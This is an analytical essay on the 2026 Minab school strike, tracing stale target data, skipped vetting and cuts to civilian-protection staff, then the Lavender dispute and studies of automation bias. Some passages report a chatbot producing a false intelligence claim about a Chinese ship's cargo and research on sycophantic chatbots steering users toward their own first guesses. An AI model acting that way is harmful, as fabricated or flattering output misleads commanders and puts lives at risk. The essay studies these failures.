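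Analysts could have learned from public sources that the building was a school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, as Semafor's technology editor notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). A routine comparison of target entries with public maps and directories could have caught the error at any time after the school opened, with little effort.

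One reason nobody made that comparison may be that the site mattered little for most of those years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US military, concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea, and historically gave Iran's navy a lower priority. That would explain neglect in peacetime, but not why nobody reviewed the entry again once planners had made the navy a top target.

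### The 2019 note and the database

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the people choosing targets never saw the note. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the finding did not spread far enough among military and intelligence staffs and target developers did not know about it.

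The central store of target data, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or even 20 years old, so Minab was not an isolated case. The DIA runs MIDB and is responsible for its automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing problems in the system. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson spoke in general terms about its analysts' thorough work.

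Whether MARS would have saved the school if it had arrived on time depends on what engineers would have connected to it. Without a link to the analyst's tool, a modern database would have held the same wrong label and delivered it faster. The old database could have held the correction if the analyst, or a colleague assigned to pass on such findings, had typed it in. The missing check was a rule that any finding that contradicts a target entry must go to the entry's owner, who must accept or reject it. Software makes such a rule easier to enforce, but an office could also run it by email.

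After 2019 the building went through several more reviews, but nobody updated the database, and public accounts do not explain why. The pictures in use were seven years old at the time of the strike, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder, so they would date from about 2019. By then, according to Bloomberg, the painted walls and playground had been visible from space for at least a year. If both reports are right, the old pictures already showed a school, so their age cannot be the whole explanation.

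Albergotti offers a different reason. Without older images to compare, reviewers would not have noticed that the wall and the separate entrance were new, and so would have had little reason to doubt the label. This is plausible for the wall and the football pitch, since military compounds contain many walls and soldiers play football, but it is less convincing for playground markings. The reviewers may have been checking something else, such as whether the compound was still standing or whether the coordinates were accurate. Those reviews could have done harm if the database records the date of the latest review but not what the reviewer examined, because three reviews of the coordinates would then make it look as if three people had confirmed a false description.

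### The last checks before the strike

The DIA's label then passed to Central Command. According to The New York Times, two checks should have applied. When the DIA's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update them with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite imagery. Officers at Central Command are also responsible for verifying what any intelligence agency sends them, but they sometimes do not in the opening days of a war. In March investigators did not yet know how the outdated data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA had newer information that it failed to send.

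When offices share responsibility in this way, each can assume that another has done the checking. The US military had made this mistake before. In 1999 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was spread thin.

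The Minab compound was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Former military leaders told Albergotti that such a site would have come from a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and that military lawyers review. The Washington Post also reported that the school was on a US target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Legal review was unlikely to catch this error. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will correctly advise that it is a lawful target in a war, and checking whether the description is accurate is a separate task.

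US doctrine calls that task target vetting. Intelligence staff examine whether the information behind a target is accurate. Commanders must distinguish military from civilian objects even without vetting, but they are not required to order this procedure. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the vetting process. If someone did, it is also unclear why vetting failed. Vetters who consulted only the target database would have found nothing wrong with the label. Adding more reviewers cannot correct this kind of shared-source error if they all rely on the same database.

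The experts who spoke to Albergotti said human reviewers would also have looked at the target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel and mark any changes. A comparison reaching back to 2013 would almost certainly have shown the new wall, but nobody has said whether a reviewer asked for one. The obvious weakness is that the comparison is run only after a person becomes suspicious, and a stale entry that looks normal gives nobody a reason for suspicion. Running it on every target whose entry is more than, say, two years old would fix this.

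The no-strike list was a further safeguard. It contains protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques, so planners can check whether any of their targets are on it. Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date. Comparing the two lists is useful only if they come from separate sources. An analyst who consults the target database before adding schools to the no-strike list would leave out the Minab school.

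The pace of the campaign put pressure on all these checks. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Wall Street Journal put the number at over 3,000 in the first days. The total reached 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's rate. The pace left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg. They used the Maven Smart System to build and examine lists of proposed targets in minutes instead of hours.

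Haste can explain a failure in those last days, but not one in the nine years before them. Fast software also does not by itself reduce the time for checking. If a program cuts the time needed to assemble a target file from three hours to ten minutes, a commander can use the time saved to verify the file or to approve more files. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the military uses such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review each one.

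### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

In 2022 the Pentagon began the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme to map where civilians are before an attack and analyse the risks to them (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, ProPublica). The programme placed specialists in the major regional commands and supported them from the centre where Bryant worked.

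Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut most of the programme in 2025. He first asked the commanders to choose between losing 65 per cent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three and asked to keep everything, according to a memo described by Defense One (2026). Leaders at Central Command pressed to keep their full team. Megan Rose, a ProPublica reporter who saw the poll, told WNMU-FM (2026) that all the commanders had opposed the cuts but that the programme shrank to "bare, bare bones".

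Just Security reports that 10 per cent of the original staff remain and that the centre shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. The Intercept (2026) cites Admiral Cooper as saying that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. A statement from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly records that Kelly pressed Cooper on this reduction at a Senate hearing. Senators also wrote in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), that the department had removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Of these changes, this one bears most directly on Minab, because those specialists would have worked with target files before they were complete.

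According to Bloomberg, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. A rough calculation suggests that the cut made such a review less likely. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to compare one target with recent images and public maps, 1,000 targets take 250 hours, which is about three working days for ten people or more than six weeks for one. The 15 minutes are an assumption, but at any realistic figure, one person could check only a small sample of the first day's targets.

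It is less certain that the full team would have caught this target. The false label predates both the programme and the cuts, and it remained in the database while the programme was growing. The cuts removed people who might have found the error and, according to Bryant, stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists. But Bryant also says that the lists were out of date while he still worked there. A former Pentagon official therefore went further than the evidence in telling the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

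### How firm the evidence is

Much of this account rests on officials who spoke anonymously about an unfinished inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the general leading the inquiry submitted a first draft of its report in April and Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon had not released the findings by late November. The table groups the claims by type of evidence.

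| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a school, separate from the base | Satellite images, public listings, 157 named victims | Established |
| A US missile hit it | Weapon type, verified video from the adjoining base, anonymous officials, Cooper's "correlated" | Very strong, though Trump disputes it |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten to one | Cooper, by name | Established |
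| Target data labelled the school as military | Anonymous officials, in several outlets | Strong, without a published document |
| An analyst recorded the change in 2019 in an unlinked tool | Anonymous officials, in several outlets | Fairly strong |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg | Plausible, from a single outlet |
| Someone carried out formal target vetting | None either way | Unknown |

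Agreement among newspapers is weaker evidence if their reporters spoke to the same few officials. The sources may also want to shift blame. An officer at Central Command has reason to stress the DIA's bad data, and an intelligence official has reason to stress that Central Command should have checked it. But the accounts agree on a detail about the 2019 note that embarrasses the intelligence agencies and does not excuse the command, so deliberate blame-shifting is less likely to explain it.

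### Whether AI was to blame

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics suspected Claude, which was then part of Maven. Investigators had considered whether AI models or data-processing programs caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the source. They described the mistake as a common human error in wartime.

Albergotti's sources agreed and blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Their view is well supported on the origin of the label. The site was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, so no model needed to discover it, and the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not to re-examine fixed ones. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. But this describes what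 a program could have done if someone had asked it to search, and is not evidence of what Maven did with the Minab file or whether people checked less because they had Maven.

Reports differ on what Claude contributed to the campaign. The Decoder writes that the model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Times, Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, and points to outdated data and the accelerated process that led to the strike. Maven's involvement is harder to rule out because the system supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to Reuters reporting cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Klare reports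 that, according to senior officials, Maven also helped identify the highest-priority targets and choose weapons for them. It may therefore have ranked the Minab site or matched it with a missile without having found it.

The second explanation appeared in September, when Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased internal review. They said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI had all contributed. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. The headline of Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon blamed AI, overstates this finding, because the review apparently treated reliance on AI as one of several causes. In November, O'Connor summarized the reported causes as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. "Ignored" may be unfair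 to the target developers if the warning was the 2019 note, which apparently never reached them.

The accounts from March and September are compatible, because the first explains how the false label arose and the second explains why nobody corrected it in the last days before the strike. People failed to update the record, and people at a later stage may have relied on software to detect that failure, although nobody had set it up to do so.

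Reviewers who wrongly believe that software screens for old data may miss more errors than reviewers who know it does not. Suppose that final reviewers catch 80 per cent of stale entries when they examine every file, and miss 20 per cent. If they examine only half of the files because they trust the software to screen for old data, they catch 40 per cent and miss 60 per cent. The number of missed errors triples even though the software has introduced none, and investigators looking for a malfunction in the program would find nothing. Bloomberg's sources have not publicly established how many people at Central Command held the mistaken belief or whether it changed their work, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened there.

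Responsibility for such an alert would also have been unclear inside the Pentagon. At the time of the strike, the Chief Digital and AI Office managed Maven's text-based functions and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled its work with images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A warning that a written entry no longer matched a satellite image would have needed both organizations. In March a memo moved oversight of the whole system to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

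Several scholars think that asking whether a human or a machine was at fault is the wrong way to frame the case. Woodcock and Dorsey, for example, argue that AI sped up the use of old intelligence but did not necessarily create it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, regardless of who or what produced it. He said that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can produce such errors faster.

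The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof holds the institution responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan: one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The comparison suggests that AI isn't needed to explain why the US military hits the wrong people, but it does not show whether AI made the Minab error more likely or harder to catch. RUSI calls the faulty historical data a human error and says the cuts to civilian protection probably made matters worse, again treating the database and the missing checks as separate causes.

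Each explanation calls for a different repair. If the label was the whole problem, the DIA should connect its databases and finish MARS. If reviewers relied on a function that did not exist, Central Command should also tell its staff exactly what Maven checks. If reviewers had too little time, neither repair would be enough without fewer targets or more reviewers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for such posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

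Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The first claim is reasonable as a description of who owns the data. The second depends on what the software was meant to do, and Maven may have met its specification in full. Lewis holds the customer partly responsible, saying that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. To judge Palantir's position properly, an investigator would need the contract, the training material and any company statements about what Maven would detect.

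After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people have missed. Erfan interprets these functions as closing exactly the gap that investigators found. They show that such a check was technically possible within months, but they do not prove that the earlier version was defective, since a company can improve a product that already did what the buyer ordered. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was reporting on the company's new focus on civilian protection.

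Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World. Analysts now receive more open-source information about civilian activity around a target, and staff must follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. These changes address the right error, because public information does not depend on the old label. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, which the analyst in 2019 also left uncorrected. If Maven flags a school and an analyst removes the site from that day's list, the false entry stays in the database until someone changes it by hand, and another planner can retrieve it for the next list.

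## Why human reviewers miss false recommendations

Militaries often defend decision-support systems by pointing out that a person approves every recommendation. For example, an Israeli intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on anything the army's "big data processing" systems recommend. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

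Human approval makes a recommendation safe only if the reviewer would notice a false one and stop it. Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the source of the recommendation, enough time to use it, and the skill to judge it. They must also be able to see where each claim came from and be free to reject the recommendation. If one of these conditions is missing, the others may not help. A reviewer with five hours but no second source can only reread the file, which may be what happened in the reviews of the Minab school.

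### The Chinese ship and the loss of provenance

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from, when it was obtained and how it was changed. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a report had lost this record. CNN reported the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relying on four anonymous sources.

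An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a programme to build nuclear weapons. With more help from AI, the analyst rewrote this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the result circulated within the military, as Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) recounts. The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

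Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that armed personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely. They discovered a chatbot's mistake and halted the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

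The first use of AI created the false claim, and the second made it harder to doubt by putting it in a standard report. On the analyst's screen, the claim was clearly a chatbot's answer to a question, but readers of a standard report assume that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence. Suppose that commanders have found 95 in 100 such reports to be right, while a chatbot reads manifests correctly 70 times in 100. If the format hides the chatbot's role, commanders will trust its claim as if it were 95 per cent likely to be right, when the likelihood is only 70 per cent.

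CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not say where the ship was headed. Nobody has named the chatbot or said whether it was a commercial or government product. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, but the model may instead have misread an ambiguous cargo description or connected the manifest with signals about a different ship. The many news articles about the case do not corroborate one another, because they all rely on CNN's sources.

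It is also unclear why officials looked again. A plan to board a Chinese vessel may have seemed risky enough to justify a second look, and a boarding takes time to prepare. A building on a list of a thousand targets for the same day would probably get less attention. The commanders who read only the finished report had accepted it. The officials caught the error by going back to the evidence, which they could do because the report could still be traced to its sources.

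CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The number is unknown, and the errors people discover are probably not representative. Schuler reports that each organisation chooses its own AI systems and safety procedures, and that there is no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

The Washington Post reported that the Israeli military had a similar problem before the Gaza war. Its research division prepared daily intelligence reports that senior commanders used to review potential targets. Analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the reports left out whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the newspaper. The official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew the difference.

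Language models may make it harder for reviewers to tell who wrote a report, because they give all text a similar style. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) that this "washes away signals about who the author is". A commander who knows two analysts can often tell the cautious one from the confident one by how they write, but loses that clue if both use the same chatbot to draft their reports.

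### Time and the Lavender dispute

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for finding suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It had learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for people who shared them. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

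One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The army approved this procedure about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The officers therefore knew that about one in ten of the people marked did not belong to Hamas's military wing.

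That error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate probably lay between 7 and 13 per cent, or between about 2,500 and 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. The rate also applied only to the minimum rating the army required at the time. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", which would normally add more mistakes. The result also depended on who counted as an operative. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted some ministry employees as correctly identified.

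Twenty seconds is enough to tell whether a voice is male. The check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had received a militant's old phone, an error B. described as common. More time would not have helped unless officers had looked at other evidence, and the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. At 20 seconds each, 60 targets take 20 minutes. B.'s account suggests that the checks were short partly because the procedure required so little, and not only because officers lacked time.

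The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the claims in a statement to The Guardian, saying that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly described such tools as only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, with fuller review afterwards.

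The denial and the officers' accounts are partly compatible, since the directives can require an independent examination even if some units skipped it. The claim that Lavender was only a database is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said his team then sets the threshold. Three people familiar with the systems later told The Washington Post that Lavender scores how likely a person is to be a militant.

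The Post's investigation, published about 14 months into the war and based on interviews with more than a dozen people, reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other sites, took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender. Two people said the army reduced this to one at the outset of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. "In the beginning of the war, they cut the work in half," said another person, who considered this acceptable in a war but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

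The twenty-second figure was one officer's account of how he handled one kind of target, not an average for the whole army. The later reporting supports the broader claim that checks became weaker and sometimes disappeared, but some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

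The scale of the campaign makes thorough vetting of every target unlikely. The IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, or about 450 a day since the war began. Vetting 450 targets would take about 280 eight-hour shifts a day at five hours per target, or about three shifts at three minutes per target. The unit that produced targets had about 300 soldiers working around the clock, and they had other tasks. Some of the 12,000 targets came from a list that analysts had checked before the war, so the workload was probably lower than this calculation implies.

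### Pressure to approve

Reviewers also need to be free to reject recommendations. Officers told +972 Magazine that once the army had approved the use of Lavender, they had to treat its output essentially as an order. B. said his superiors demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". A former senior US military official described the same pressure to Defense One, saying that after about two weeks of any conflict, a military has worked through its prepared list and begins to demand new targets.

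Outsiders can seldom observe this pressure directly, but the share of recommendations that reviewers reject gives some indication of it. If 10 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject 4 per cent of the total, then at least 6 per cent are wrong and still approved. The figure is higher if some of the rejected recommendations were right. A low rejection rate alone proves little, since the recommendations may be accurate, so an examiner also needs an independent estimate of the error rate, which the army reportedly had for Lavender.

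People who notice a mistake must also be able to reach someone who can act on it. Junior analysts in Unit 8200 could once bypass their superiors and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior leaders told The Washington Post that the emphasis on technology had weakened this practice. They said an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders before the attack of 7 October 2023. That analyst was trying to report a threat, but an analyst who doubts a target needs the same access.

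### Experiments on trust and skill

Reviewers may accept a false recommendation even when they have the time, evidence and permission to reject it. Psychologists study this tendency, called automation bias, by giving people advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong and comparing their answers with those of people who receive correct advice or none.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with people who worked alone, these participants were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even when it had misled them. Time pressure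 and payment for correct answers changed overall scores, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy in both cases.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Nobody told their participants which answers were false, so most of them may not have noticed. Defense One describes them as relying on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, but the main comparison does not show that they knew. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" is of little use to a reviewer who cannot tell which recommendation is mistaken.

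A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths of Princeton asked 557 people to discover the hidden rule behind a series of numbers with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the person's first guess. Participants who received random examples that followed the rule discovered it about five times as often. Something similar could have happened in the ship case if the analyst already suspected nuclear cargo when questioning the chatbot, but no published account gives the wording of the question.

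Both of these experiments used puzzles. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that came closer to a targeting decision. In them, 558 people briefly saw aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, no better than guessing. They had independent information, having seen the marks themselves, but their memory was uncertain and they deferred to the robot.

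The tendency to over-rely on AI varies with how much people know about it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some users more trusting.

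Training in AI did not prevent doctors in a 2025 trial in Pakistan from being misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

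Expertise in the task itself helps more, though not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent.

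Long use of AI may also erode reviewers' expertise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop.

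An organisation can lose the necessary skill more directly, by reassigning the people who have it. The Washington Post reports that Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists while expanding its engineering staff. An internal audit had found that some of the unit's AI systems for Arabic misinterpreted key slang words. Hamas members often called a bomb "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, and one system could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. A reviewer without good Arabic cannot correct this kind of error, however much time the army allows.

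Most of these participants were members of the public or medical staff. Soldiers and intelligence analysts have more training in their own tasks, which should help them, but they work under orders and often cannot find out later whether they were right. Without that feedback, they can hardly learn when to trust a system. The experiments show that automation bias is common across very different tasks, but their percentages should not be applied to a military headquarters.

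### Whether unaided people would do better

The strongest reply is that people also make mistakes without AI, and AI can catch some of them. People introduced the false label in the Minab case, and Albergotti argues that AI can take in far more information than they could. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

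*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with AI usually did better than people working alone. But on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. When the AI was more accurate than the person, people tended to make the results worse by overruling it when it was right.

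AI can raise average accuracy and still make people worse at catching its errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured this drop in error detection in a flight simulation with 80 students. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had never had it.

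Both effects can occur together. Suppose that unaided analysts judge 80 per cent of 1,000 target files correctly, and an AI judges 940 of them correctly. Analysts who see the AI's answers are right on 98 per cent of the files it got right and 20 per cent of the 60 it got wrong.

| Files | Judged correctly without AI | Judged correctly with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 940 on which the AI is right | 752 | 921 |
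| 60 on which the AI is wrong | 48 | 12 |
| All 1,000 | 800 | 933 |

With AI, the analysts make 67 mistakes instead of 200, so a commander has good reason to use it. But they miss 48 of the AI's 60 errors, so their approval does little to stop the errors it is meant to catch. If the analysts use the time saved to process three times as many files, they make about 200 mistakes again. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, has said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. After such an increase, there could be many more mistakes in total even if the error rate per target fell.

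Neither side in the Lavender dispute has published a comparison of analysts' errors with and without AI, which would settle the matter. A military could run this comparison on old files for targets whose true nature later became clear, including sites that had changed use and sites with outdated entries. It would randomly assign serving analysts to judge the files without AI, with AI under the usual procedure, or with AI under a stricter one, and would also score the AI alone. Every group would need the same raw intelligence and the same number of working hours. Examiners would then count the civilian sites approved and the military sites rejected, per file and per hour.

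Such a test would have to be large because the worst errors are rare. Each group would have to judge about 2,300 files to distinguish an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 1 per cent with reasonable confidence. A small exercise that found no difference would therefore prove little. Field data on civilian deaths after Maven's introduction cannot replace the experiment, because the choice of targets and weapons also affects the number of deaths.

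### Review designs with experimental support

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer has the most direct evidence behind it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice only after making a first choice, waiting, or asking for it. They followed wrong advice less often than those who got the advice and an explanation immediately. They also liked these designs less, so an organisation that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the safer version.

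Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation may also reject more correct recommendations. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, so lack of time need not rule the method out. In targeting, rejecting a correct recommendation usually causes a delay, while accepting a false one can kill people, so the extra disagreement may be justified.

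The method works only if reviewers form their first opinion from evidence the system did not use. An officer who started from the warehouse's database entry would have made the same mistake as the system.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images similar to airport baggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A more accurate AI can therefore make its remaining errors harder to find. Inserting known errors addresses this problem by making errors more common for the reviewer, and airports already insert images of weapons into baggage scans for this purpose.

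People check a machine's recommendations more after they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later verified more of its recommendations than those who had only been told it could fail. But the training did not remove the risk of following a false diagnosis.

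Planted errors can also be used to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. If one file in 50 is a plant and a reviewer handles 60 files a day, the reviewer will see 100 plants in about four months. A reviewer who catches 80 of them probably has a true catch rate between 70 and 87 per cent. The plants must include old entries that agree with everything else on the screen, or the measured rate will be too high. The software must also prevent anyone from acting on a plant, for instance by using only files from past operations.

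Some popular remedies have weaker support. Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list several explanations and score each piece of evidence against all of them. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent. A checklist that tells reviewers to "consider alternatives" may work no better.

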